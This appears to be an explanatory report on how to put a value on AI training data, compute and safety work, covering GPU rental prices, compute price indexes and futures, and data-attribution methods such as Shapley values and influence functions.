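# How to value training data, compute and safety work in AI development

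## What does it mean to put a value on data, compute or safety work?

Putting a value on an input to artificial intelligence (AI) means attaching a figure, usually in money, to something a developer (a company or laboratory that trains AI models) uses to make a model. These inputs include data, the examples from which a model learns; compute, the processing done by AI chips; and safety work, the research, testing, monitoring and safeguards meant to make a model less likely to cause harm. Compute has quoted prices, but the market for data is thin and disputed, and there is almost no market for safety work. A developer deciding what to buy, a data owner deciding what to charge and a regulator deciding what to require may all put different figures on the same input, often without any of them being wrong.

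### How the inputs go into a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development as a series of overlapping stages. Developers first collect raw text, images and other material, remove duplicates and harmful passages, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, while an algorithm adjusts the model to correct its errors. Post-training then refines the model on more specific material, which takes a good deal of human labour. After that, the developer builds the model into a product, releases it and keeps updating it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) observes that data matters for its volume in pre-training and for its quality in post-training.

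People measure compute in arithmetic operations or in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. Training takes only part of a laboratory's compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides that compute among inference (running a finished model to serve users), capability research (training stronger models and looking for better methods) and safety research.

Safety work happens at several stages of AI development. Developers filter training data, adjust the model in post-training, test it before release, and run software that blocks dangerous requests after release. Research on how to make a model pursue the goals its developer intends, or on what goes on inside it, runs alongside all of this. Most of these tasks need chips and skilled people, so the categories overlap. An hour of chip time spent testing a model is both compute and safety work, and anyone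 who values both has to decide which category to count it in.

### Cost, price and willingness to pay

*The Value of Data Assets* (2021), a study by Frontier Economics for the British government, sorts methods of valuing data into those that look at cost, at the market and at use. In an invented example, the owner of a dataset of ten thousand solved chemistry problems paid chemists 2 million dollars to write them and sells copies for 5 million. The dataset is worth 2 million dollars by cost and 5 million by market price, but its value in use depends on who uses it. One developer, Alder, has a model that is poor at chemistry and expects the data to bring in 20 million dollars of extra profit. Another, Birch, already holds the same problems and would gain nothing.

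The 2 million is a cost-based value, which is either the amount spent to produce something or the amount it would take to produce it today. Accountants call the first historic cost and the second replacement cost. The case for using either is that organisations invest in an asset only when they expect to get back more than they put in, so its cost ought to be a minimum estimate of its value. But cost can exceed value. *Methods for valuing data*, from Internet of Water, points out that some organisations collect data first and never find a use for them. Cost can also understate value when data are a by-product. The questions people type into a website cost its owner very little to keep and might be worth a great deal. Deciding which costs to count can be difficult too, since a company that builds its own customer database gets both data and software from the same wages.

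The 5 million is a market price, the amount buyers actually pay. Treating it as a measure of worth assumes that enough similar sales take place, that no seller can dictate terms and that buyers know what they are getting. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending and regulation, starts from market prices, strips out taxes and subsidies, and looks for other methods where a market works badly. Data fits these assumptions less well than most goods do. Another copy costs the seller almost nothing, so the seller cannot set a price by adding a margin to the cost of a copy. Sellers instead charge as much as each customer is willing to pay, as the OECD's *Measuring the value of data and data flows* (2022) explains. The 5 million may therefore be no more than the amount the last customer agreed to pay.

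The 20 million is Alder's willingness to pay, the most it would give up to get the dataset. Birch's is zero. This approach assumes that somebody can isolate what the data add to Alder's chemistry revenue, which also depends on its chips, engineers and name. It also assumes that Alder has no cheaper way to get the same result. If Alder could hire the chemists itself and have the problems in time for 2 million, it should not pay 5 million, let alone 20 million. Having the data would still be worth 20 million to Alder, but this particular copy would be worth only 2 million. The example therefore also supposes that the chemists would take a year and that Alder launches in the spring, before they could finish.

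When nobody can calculate a profit, economists estimate what people are willing to pay, either from their behaviour, such as how much more they pay for houses near a park, or by asking them in surveys. The UK government allows surveys in its appraisals only where robust evidence from behaviour is lacking, because survey answers tend to be biased or inconsistent.

An owner's willingness to accept is the least they would take to part with something or allow its use. Here it is 3 million, because the owner also sells textbooks and some readers will ask the model instead of buying them. Any price between 3 and 20 million therefore leaves both Alder and the owner better off. The sale creates a gain of 17 million whatever the price, and the price determines only how they split it. At 5 million, Alder gains 15 million and the owner gains 2 million. No price would leave both Birch and the owner better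 off.

All these numbers are correct, even though they differ by a factor of ten. The gap for a real dataset is harder to estimate. A 2021 review by Frontier Economics found no empirical work that applied the different methods to the same assets, and very few organisations that valued their data at all.

### The value of one more unit

Most decisions are about a little more or a little less of something, and for these a total or an average can mislead. Marginal value is what one more unit adds, given what is already there. For Birch, the marginal value of another copy of the chemistry problems is zero. Average and marginal value can differ widely even when nothing is a duplicate. In a second model, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats customers' benefit as the square root of the compute that serves them, for a given quality of AI model. So 100 units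 of compute give 10 units of benefit, an average of 0.1 each, while the hundredth unit adds only about 0.05. A developer that priced its next unit at the average would pay about twice what the unit adds. The square root is Gan's assumption, not a measurement, but any curve that flattens produces some gap between average and marginal value.

The marginal value of an input also depends on the other inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as the joint product of data, several types of compute and human labour, and stresses that a shortage of one can hold back the rest. A developer whose chips are idle for lack of good data gains little from more chips. This makes credit hard to divide. Suppose a model earns $100 million and would earn nothing if either its data or its compute were removed. Each input's marginal value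 is then $100 million, and the two add up to $200 million, twice what the model earns. One solution is the Shapley value, which credits each contributor with its average added value over every order in which contributors could join.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that somebody gives up. A developer that runs safety tests on its own chips for a week pays nobody to use them, but it loses whatever the chips would have earned from customers. If the chips would have been idle, it loses almost nothing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faces this trade-off. It describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to Gan, and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

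A shadow price is what one more unit of a limited resource would add to the goal being pursued, whether or not anyone sells that resource. If a developer is using all its chips, cannot get more before the spring, and would earn $6 from one more GPU-hour, the shadow price of a GPU-hour is $6, even if the lease works out at $2 per GPU-hour.

A little notation shows where the figure comes from. Let the developer divide K hours among customers (i), capability research (x) and safety research (s), so that i + x + s = K, and let V(i, x, s) stand for whatever it is trying to make as large as possible. At the best division, provided every use gets some hours,

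∂V/∂i = ∂V/∂x = ∂V/∂s = λ

When hours are allocated in the best way, the last hour adds the same amount, λ, in every use, because otherwise the developer could do better by moving an hour to where it adds more. This amount is the shadow price of an hour. It need not be in money. Gan's model of safety compute has no prices, and the tradeoff is between lost customer services and the chance of catastrophe. The shadow price depends on what V includes, so a developer that counts only its profits and a regulator that also counts harm to strangers will get different shadow prices for the same chip.

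### Why the inputs behave differently

A chip running one job cannot run another, and an unused hour is lost. One GPU-hour on a given type of chip is also much like the next, so buyers can compare offers. The market price is therefore a sensible first estimate of what compute is worth, but it may not be enough, because developers commit early. Gan cites one leading laboratory that obtains most of its compute under multi-year commitments, made well before it uses the chips. In a busy month, an hour can be worth far more to such a laboratory than it pays, and in a slack month far less.

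Data is non-rival, meaning that many people can use it at once without leaving less for others. It is usually still excludable, since an owner can refuse access. Suppose a university group would pay half a million dollars for the chemistry problems, but the price is 5 million. The group goes without, and half a million dollars of benefit is lost even though another copy would cost nothing. But if the owner gave copies away, it would have had no reason to hire the chemists.

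The value of data varies between buyers far more than the value of a chip-hour does. It depends on what the buyer already holds, what the buyer wants to do and, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note, who else has access. Exclusive access commands a premium, so the advantage a file brings is rival even though the file itself is non-rival. Alder's 20 million might shrink to very little if all its competitors bought the problems too. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also describe a "verification paradox", in which a buyer must examine data to judge their quality but could copy them while doing so.

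The value of safety work depends on whose benefits are counted, because much of the benefit can be an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction. Suppose an accident with a model would cost its developer $100 million and everyone else $900 million, and that $3 million of testing would cut the chance of it by one percentage point. The testing would save the developer $1 million on average, so a developer that looks only at its own accounts will not do it. It would save society as a whole, including the developer, $10 million on average. The $1 million is the private value of the work and the $10 million is its social value. More careful measurement would not close the gap, because the two values count benefits to different groups of people.

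Some of the benefit of a company's safety work goes to other companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that supplies several firms, all of which gain from its safety spending. The firms respond by spending less themselves, but not by enough to lower the total. The benefits of safety research spread more widely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this research as close to a public good, with most of the cost up front and results that others can use. Even with these shared benefits, companies don't always invest too little. In the 2026 model, the firms compete with one another over safety and generally invest more than would be best for the industry or for the welfare of the market.

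Safety work also lacks a consistent unit. Compute can be measured in GPU-hours, but an hour of safety research may produce a method that protects every later model, or nothing. Gan remarks that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, so any calculation of willingness to pay is missing a central number.

For data and compute too, the value depends on which effects analysts count. Frontier Economics counted only private value, the benefit to the organisation that uses the data. The UK government asks its officials to estimate social value, which includes effects on health, security and the environment, but only for UK residents. That could leave out much of the good or harm done by a model used worldwide.

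### Which decisions need a value

A developer deciding whether to buy a dataset or rent more chips has to compare the most it would pay with the price and with the cost of getting the same thing another way. The seller's costs matter only as a hint about how low a price the seller might accept. To split a budget, the developer needs to know the marginal values of data, compute and safety work, meaning what the next million dollars spent on each would add.

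Compensation is more contentious because the parties have reasons to favour different methods, and the choice of method may settle most of the dispute. An author whose book was used for training without consent can cite the sum they would have accepted for its use. The developer can cite the price of a licence for a similar book, or how little the model's performance would drop without this one.

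A regulator writing a rule needs an estimate of social value but often won't have one. If the harms include deaths, governments can use the value of a statistical life, which is the value of preventing one death, inferred from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If the social value still can't be estimated, the UK government suggests working backwards to what it calls a switching value, the figure at which a proposal stops being worthwhile. For example, a testing rule that costs 3 million dollars per model and cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point breaks even if the accident would do 300 million dollars of damage. The regulator can then ask whether an accident of that size is plausible, which is easier than estimating what the testing is worth.

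## What does compute cost, and why do its published prices differ so widely?

Developers buy chips or rent time on someone else's. An analyst can estimate a training run's cost by counting the full purchase price of the chips, by counting only the part of that price that corresponds to the share of the chips' working life the run used, or by multiplying the run's GPU-hours by a rental rate. These methods can give estimates for the same run that differ more than tenfold. The rental estimate also depends on which rate the analyst uses, since several are published for the same chip.

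### Three ways to cost a training run

A hypothetical training run that uses 50,000 chips around the clock for 90 days takes 108 million GPU-hours. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the servers, cabling and cooling, the purchase price is $2.5 billion. A developer that owns no chips needs that money before it can start, so the figure helps show who can afford to train such a model. But it overstates the cost of the run, because the developer still has 50,000 working chips when the run ends.

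Amortised cost charges the run only for the part of the chips' life that it uses up. In its simplest form,

cost per GPU-hour = P ÷ (L × 8,760 × u) + r

Here P is the price of the equipment per chip, L is its working life in years, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, u is the share of those hours in which the chip does paid or useful work, and r is the hourly cost of electricity, premises and staff. A chip in use 80 percent of the time for five years works 35,040 hours, so at the illustrative price of $50,000 its capital cost is $1.43 an hour. Over three years it works 21,024 hours, and the capital cost rises to $2.38 an hour. Excluding r, the run costs $154 million if the chips last five years and $257 million if they last three.

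The formula omits the return that investors expect. Someone who wants 15 percent a year on a $50,000 chip needs about $14,900 back in each of five years, or $2.13 per working hour. Over three years, they need $3.12 per hour. So a rent well above $1.43 an hour may include no unusual profit. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, specialist clouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) lock in annual percentage returns in the teens on most of their four- and five-year contracts.

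The rental method multiplies GPU-hours by a market rate. At an illustrative $3 an hour, the run costs $324 million. Analysts use this method even for developers that own their chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) justify this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by arguing that owning and renting should cost the same in a competitive market. Developers would buy chips if renting were much more expensive, and nobody would buy chips to rent out if renting were much cheaper. They concede that the market is not competitive, because Nvidia supplies a huge fraction of the chips. However, they cite a paper from the research group Epoch AI that found the two methods give fairly similar results.

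Estimating the cost of a real run from outside takes a lot of guesswork. For four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek), Whitfill and Wu started from Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, matched each laboratory with its cloud provider's rental rate, and guessed which chips it used each year. The total cost also includes research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to all four laboratories in every year, and call the result the coarsest of their variables. If the ratio held for the invented run, experiments would add 36 million GPU-hours and raise the cost by a third at any hourly rate.

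The invented run is close to the scale at which laboratories now rent computing. SemiAnalysis describes contracts for clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts or more, and a 100-megawatt cluster holds about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. On the assumptions above, using all of that cluster for three months would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, before salaries, data and failed attempts. A newspaper could just as fairly report $2.5 billion, so a rule that applied above a certain "training cost" would have to define the term.

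### How long a chip keeps its value

Much of the disagreement over the cost of owning compute is about L, the chip's working life. Some clouds depreciate their chips over six years, which lowers the capital cost in the example to $1.19 an hour. Suppose a cloud rents the chip out for $2.50 an hour and spends $0.50 an hour running it. It reports a profit of $0.81 an hour if it assumes a six-year life and a loss of $0.38 if it assumes three years, though its cash income is the same. After three years, the chip's book value is $25,000 under the six-year assumption and zero under the three-year one. Until late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts criticized any cloud that assumed six years.

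The argument that chips have a short useful life rests on competition from newer ones. Customers pay for work done, so if a new chip does three times as much work per hour as an old one and rents for $6 an hour, nobody should pay more than $2 an hour for the old one, even if it still runs well. Most observers expected this to happen to the H100, the Nvidia chip that most AI systems run on, once Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, arrived in quantity.

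SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, a fall of about 44 percent between the midpoints. By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10 to $2.70, and its midpoint was almost four fifths of the 2023 level. Some owners were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

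An older chip is a better test of a six-year life. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and in August 2026 Carmen Li, chief executive of the price-data firm Silicon Data, said that rents for both the A100 and the H100 had risen about 20 percent since January. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* reports her explanation that smaller models still run well on old chips. She compares the chips to ships and aircraft, which lose value every year but keep earning money.

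This is good evidence that a six-year life is possible, but weaker evidence that it is normal. The $2 ceiling in the example applies only while customers can get the new chip, and in early 2026 they often could not. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage partly to demand from coding agents and image and video generators, and partly to a jump in memory prices, which led some operators to delay or abandon new servers. If supply catches up, the ceiling will apply again. SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals for clients, and Silicon Data sells price data to the firms that finance the chips, so neither is disinterested.

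### What renters pay

The same chip has several prices at any one time. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*, an Arabic version of a Financial Times column, reports that the rent of an H100 reached $8 an hour in early 2024. SemiAnalysis gives $5.78 for the first quarter of that year on its composite index, which mixes many kinds of listing, and $2.50 to $3.10 on one-year contracts. Two accurate quotes for an H100 could therefore have differed by about a factor of three.

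Part of the difference comes from the length of the commitment. A customer who rents on demand can leave after an hour, and the provider carries the risk that the chip then stands idle. Under the amortisation formula, if use falls from 80 percent to 50 percent, the capital cost over five years rises from $1.43 an hour to $2.28, so the provider needs about 60 percent more per hour to recover the same outlay. A customer who signs for a year or more takes over that risk and usually gets a lower rate. Long contracts also help the provider because it can borrow against them.

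Providers also differ in how often they change their prices. On-demand providers tend to hold a posted price for months and let occupancy rise and fall. Spot prices, which clouds charge for spare capacity, can move much faster. SemiAnalysis reported customers competing in early 2026 to pay $14 an hour for B200 chips on Amazon's spot market. That was nearly four times its composite index for the same chip, which was $3.68 in a table that runs to April.

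Most of the compute market, by value, is in contracts with private prices. SemiAnalysis divides these into contracts of roughly three months to three years, which smaller AI companies tend to sign, and contracts of four or five years, which the big laboratories use to reserve whole clusters. It regards the one-year price as the most sensitive sign of a shortage because it reflects demand from buyers crowded out by the large deals. That price rose 38 percent, from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Both figures are midpoints, and the March range was $2.00 to $2.70.

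Silicon Data's more recent rates, from early October 2026, were $2.77 an hour for the H100 and $5.86 for the B200. The H100 rate is not evidence of a further rise from $2.35, because the two figures come from indexes that collect different prices. If the invented run used B200s, its 108 million hours would cost $633 million at Silicon Data's rate and $397 million at SemiAnalysis's earlier composite rate.

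### Why the indexes disagree

A price index for compute has to decide whose prices count, and the publishers have chosen differently.

| Index | Prices that go into it | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 | Survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, checked against actual deals | Monthly |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Prices from large clouds, specialist clouds and marketplaces, plus the survey for the H100 | Hourly |
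| Silicon Data, the version chosen for US futures | On-demand rates at specialist clouds | Daily |
| CF Benchmarks, draft | On-demand rates at 15 specialist clouds and marketplaces | Hourly |
| Compute Desk | Private deals for bulk reserved capacity | Daily |

Ornn, a start-up, publishes its own index of compute prices, and the exchange group ICE plans to base futures on it. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* explains that Ornn also brokers short-term capacity between data centres and start-ups, so it earns money in the market whose price it reports. Silicon Data, which gathers prices from around 100 sources, does not broker capacity.

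The arithmetic matters less than the choice of prices, but it also affects the published figure. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a July draft, gives an example. Every hour, a program collects each provider's posted price for a single H100, removes duplicate listings and drops any price more than 24 hours old. It excludes a provider whose average has moved more than 33 percent since the last accepted reading or is more than 60 percent from the median provider's. It then averages the remaining quotes, capping each provider at a quarter of the total weight.

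The program applies that cap only once. If five providers post 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 quotes, the largest provider's weight drops from half to a quarter, and the other quarter is spread among the remaining providers. The provider with 20 quotes then ends up with 30 percent, above the cap. The rule against sudden moves is meant to catch typing errors, but it would also exclude real price changes. If every provider raised its price by 40 percent within the hour, the program would exclude them all and publish the previous value again.

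SemiAnalysis's two price series for the H100 show how much indexes can differ. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract price rose by 38 percent, while the composite index went from $2.84 to $2.80. Anyone watching only the composite would have seen a stable market in the months when on-demand capacity sold out. SemiAnalysis warns that posted prices often adjust only after contract prices have moved, and this episode supports the warning.

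### How a compute future works

A future is a contract that fixes today the price of something to be bought or sold later. CME Group (2026), which runs several of the main US futures exchanges, announced in August that it would list two futures on the rent of Nvidia chips, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Under CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, the rent of one chip for a month, and traders can buy contracts for any of the next 36 months. The contracts pay out in cash according to Silicon Data's index, with no computing delivered, and a one-cent move in the hourly rate is worth $7.30 per contract.

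Suppose a developer expects to rent 1,000 H100s next March and buys 1,000 March contracts at $2.80 an hour. If the index then stands at $3.30, the developer collects $365 per contract, or $365,000 in total. If its own rent has also risen by 50 cents an hour, this covers the increase, and it has in effect paid $2.80. If the index and its rent instead fall to $2.40, it loses $292,000 on the futures but saves the same amount on rent. A cloud provider worried about falling rents can sell futures.

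A compute future protects a company only to the extent that its index tracks the rent the company pays. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* specifies on-demand rates at specialist clouds, but big laboratories mostly pay contract rates. If a developer had hedged a one-year renewal in early 2026 with a future tied to an index like SemiAnalysis's composite, it would have collected nothing while its rent rose by more than a third. Two clusters of identical chips can also do different amounts of work, depending on how their owners have connected and configured them, and Silicon Data sells a performance test to correct for this. Similarly, Al Bayan recounts that traders who tried to create a market in internet bandwidth in 1999 could not agree on a standard unit, and the effort collapsed along with Enron, the energy company behind it.

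Compute futures prices also mean something different from oil futures prices. A trader can buy oil today, store it and deliver it next year, which ties the futures price to today's price plus storage and interest. Nobody can store a GPU-hour, so the futures price for next March is closer to a forecast, plus whatever buyers will pay for certainty. In August, Li said prices for later months were higher than current ones, which she read as buyers paying extra to secure capacity. She would treat a sustained fall in current rents as a sign of oversupply.

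CME's contracts did not start on 5 October as planned. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, had opened a consultation on 21 August. Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists opaque pricing and market concentration among the difficulties the regulator raised. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review when Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, already offered a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026). The CFTC then extended its review of both contracts to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues", as EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports. In mid-November CME's website still gave the launch date as "later this year", pending review.

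Trading has opened in Europe instead. On 3 December Compute Desk (2026) announced futures on four Nvidia chips, the H100, H200, B200 and B300, on a Cypriot-regulated platform open only to professional members. They settle against Compute Desk's index of private deals for reserved capacity, which is closer than on-demand rates to what large developers pay. One trader can easily move the price of a future that few people trade, and the announcement contained no prices or trading volumes, so it is too early to say what we can learn from these contracts about future rents.

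The ownership of the indexes is another reason for caution. CME holds shares in Silicon Data, as do several trading firms that are likely to use the contracts. The Next Web notes that this is common in commodity markets, where the companies that need a price often pay someone to publish it. Still, some futures holders may own part of the company whose index determines their gains and losses.

### When the quoted price misstates the value

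A market price measures the value of one more GPU-hour only if a buyer can get one at that price. SemiAnalysis's price table lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. When its staff looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had none left, and customers with on-demand chips were not giving them up. When chips are sold out, the posted price is only what customers with access pay. For a developer who can't get chips, the shadow price (what one more hour would be worth to them) is higher, and no index records it. SemiAnalysis suggests that AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost, in which case rents could rise a lot before customers stopped renting. It bases this largely on its own heavy use of the tools, so the multiple may not hold for other firms.

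Multi-year commitments also make the compute prices in a developer's accounts differ from market prices. Suppose a developer signed for H100s at $2.80 an hour early in 2024. By October 2025 similar chips were renting for about $1.70 on one-year terms, so its accounts overstated the value of each hour by about $1.10. By March 2026 the difference had shrunk to 45 cents. Neither difference affects what the developer should do with an hour it has already paid for. The opportunity cost should decide that, and it can depend on what subtenants would pay as well as on the developer's own projects. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters who divide up their clusters and sublet them.

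The hourly rate in a large contract also depends on how the deal is financed. Many buyers pay a quarter of the contract price in advance, which is in effect a loan to the cloud provider and makes the true price somewhat higher than the quoted one. In other deals, a large cloud provider with a top credit rating buys capacity from a specialist provider and resells it to an AI laboratory. The specialist can then borrow more cheaply, the large provider keeps a share of the revenue, and part of what the laboratory pays is a fee for the large provider's creditworthiness.

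Prices are harder to interpret when the seller also finances the buyer. Suppose a cloud provider pays $1 billion for shares in a developer that any other investor would have bought for $800 million, and the developer agrees to spend $1 billion on 400 million GPU-hours from that provider. The invoiced price is $2.50 an hour, but the developer received $200 million more than its shares were worth, so the compute cost it $2.00 an hour. The provider can report the full $1 billion as revenue, and as a shareholder it also gains if the developer grows. Sellers have reason to offer such financing when buyers are short of cash, and Nvidia has recruited six large financial firms for a $500 billion package to fund AI infrastructure. A price index that included the $2.50 but ignored the share purchase would overstate the developer's cost.

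## What is a dataset worth to the developer who trains on it?

Unlike a GPU-hour, a dataset can improve one model a great deal and do nothing for another. To value a dataset, a developer has to compare the model it gets by training on the dataset with the model it would get otherwise. Because datasets overlap, the difference depends on what else the developer trains on.

Suppose three owners hold datasets A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, and C is distinct. A model trained on A, B or both is worth $6 million to its developer before the developer pays the owners. A model trained on C alone is worth $3 million, and one trained on C plus A, B or both is worth $9 million.

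### Three measures of contribution

A dataset's standalone value is the value of a model trained on it alone. This is $6 million for A, $6 million for B and $3 million for C. A developer that paid these amounts would spend $15 million on data for a model worth $9 million.

A dataset's leave-one-out value is how much value the full model loses when the developer retrains it without that dataset. A and B are each worth $0 by this measure because the developer can drop either one and still have the other. C is worth $3 million. A developer that paid these amounts would spend only $3 million, though it would lose $6 million if the owners of A and B both withdrew.

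The Shapley value, described in the first section, averages what a dataset adds over every order of arrival. For a dataset d among N datasets,

φ(d) = (1/N) Σₖ (1/mₖ) Σ_S [U(S ∪ {d}) − U(S)]

U(S) is the worth of a model trained on the set S. For each k from 1 to N, S ranges over every set of k − 1 datasets other than d, and mₖ is the number of such sets. The formula finds the average amount d adds when it comes first, second, third and so on, then averages those averages. A adds 6 if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds 6 after C and 0 after B, an average of 3. If it comes third, it adds 0. Its Shapley value is therefore (6 + 3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 3.

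| Dataset | Standalone | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 3 | 9 |

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a model's worth among its training data that meets four conditions: data that add nothing get nothing, equally useful data get equal shares, the shares add up to exactly what the model is worth, and a dataset's value over several tests is the sum of its values on each.

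Someone could accept all four conditions and still object that the bill leaves the developer with nothing for building the model. The obvious fix is to count the developer as a fourth contributor, without whom the data are worth nothing. A then adds its 6 only when it arrives after the developer and before B, which happens in one of every six orders, so its share falls to 1. B also gets 1, C gets 1.5 and the developer gets 5.5. So the choice of who counts as a contributor changes the payments here more than any refinement of the measurement would.

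### Why owners of similar data earn more together

These figures don't forecast what the owners would get by bargaining, because the developer needs only one of A and B. If A's owner asks for $5 million, B's owner can offer the same thing for $4 million, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the least that one of them would accept. For data already on a server, that may be close to zero.

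If the two owners sell jointly, the developer has no substitute and loses $6 million by refusing, so they can ask for up to $6 million. They also gain by merging under the four-way Shapley division, receiving $3 million together instead of $1 million each. C's owner has no such reason to join, because no other dataset can replace C.

RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) applies this reasoning to writers, photographers and other people whose work ends up in training data. It proposes an exemption from American competition law so that they can negotiate as a group, as Congress allowed farm cooperatives to do in 1922. But a joint seller can also set a price too high for small developers.

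### What it costs to measure

Leave-one-out needs one extra training run for each dataset. An exact Shapley calculation needs a model for every possible combination of datasets, which is 8 for three datasets (counting the empty combination) and more than a million for twenty. The hypothetical training run in the previous section cost $324 million in compute rental, so leaving out each of twenty sources would cost about $6.5 billion. Two runs on identical data also differ because of their random starting points and the order of the examples, and that difference can easily be larger than the effect of removing one document.

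Sampling reduces the computation needed to estimate the Shapley value. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a method that shuffles the data points, adds them one at a time, records the gain from each, treats the remaining gains as zero once they become negligible, and then repeats the process with a new shuffle. The paper attempts to improve on this method, which still requires far too many training runs for a large model.

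Developers can also experiment at small scale. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) used training runs of models with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to predict the best blend of sources for a model with 8 billion. The method works for broad categories such as code or web pages, but cannot value a single author's book.

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how much a training document d affected the finished model's answer to a test question t:

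influence(d, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. ∇L is the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change with a small change in each parameter. The score is high when the changes that would make the model better at predicting d would also make it better at answering t. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the parameters change, and it corrects for parameters that affect one another. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and columns, so nobody can compute its inverse, and practical methods approximate it. The common methods need one or two passes over the training data, plus the computation to score each document, which is still a lot but far less than retraining for every document.

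An influence score estimates the leave-one-out value, so a perfect one would be about zero for both A and B. Adding the two scores would then suggest that the developer could drop both without losing anything, but dropping both would lose 6. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns about this problem in real training data, where the scores of individual documents do not add up to the effect of the group.

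Wang and colleagues found a way to compute Shapley values during a single training run. Each training step changes the model only slightly, so they approximate the step's effect on a set of test questions with a formula simple enough to solve exactly, then add up the results over all the steps. Their basic version took about as long as ordinary training, and a more accurate one took about twice as long. The more accurate version also handles duplicates better, because it lowers a document's score when the same step contains similar documents. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. About 16 percent of the text had a negative value, and when they removed it and trained again, the model reached the same loss in about 25 percent fewer steps. The developer has to choose the test questions before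 training starts, which matters a lot for payment.

### How accurate the estimates are

The 2026 tests on language models are less encouraging about individual documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence methods against retraining. They identified every training sentence that used a certain grammatical construction or connected the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and kept the questions that only the first model got right. For these questions, a good method should rank the removed sentences highest.

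On the easiest construction, as in "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the influence methods' ten top-ranked sentences were the right kind. Their best result was 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself" and 35 percent for facts. BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines, found the right sentences for reflexives every time, but the best influence method beat it on facts and two of the constructions. Many of the "wrong" sentences were still relevant, since a sentence that mentions Paris but not France may help a model learn that Paris is in France. The researchers warn that anyone who uses such scores to set compensation may pay the wrong people.

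Their fact experiment also contains a natural version of A and B. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned about 660 of the facts that its training text supported. A new model trained without the sentences behind those facts still got about 400 of them right. Presumably it had learned enough from other sentences, or had learned to guess well among the multiple-choice answers. Either way, the leave-one-out value of the removed sentences was zero for those 400 facts.

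Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how repetition affects attribution. They taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and varied the number of differently worded documents that stated each fact. An influence method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact had one document, and less than 10 percent when each had fifty. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more carefully, fell from 70 to 45 percent.

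Much of the failure came from averaging over whole documents when the evidence was in a few words. Yu and colleagues changed the loss in the formula and counted only the highest-scoring words, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. Matlin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on toxic language with a similar result. Deleting the highest-scoring 10 percent of documents cut the model's toxicity by at most 10 percent, while penalising small clusters of toxic words during training cut it by a factor of four to ten.

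The methods are improving, and some are already useful for cleaning up a training set, where mistakes about single documents tend to average out. They don't average out for an author whose payment depends on one score. The controlled tests also used small models or small sets of invented facts. Sindlinger and colleagues' whole project took 1,730 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $5,000 at October's H100 rate. They trained each model only once, so they could not say how much the scores would change in a second run.

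### Why the same data is worth different amounts

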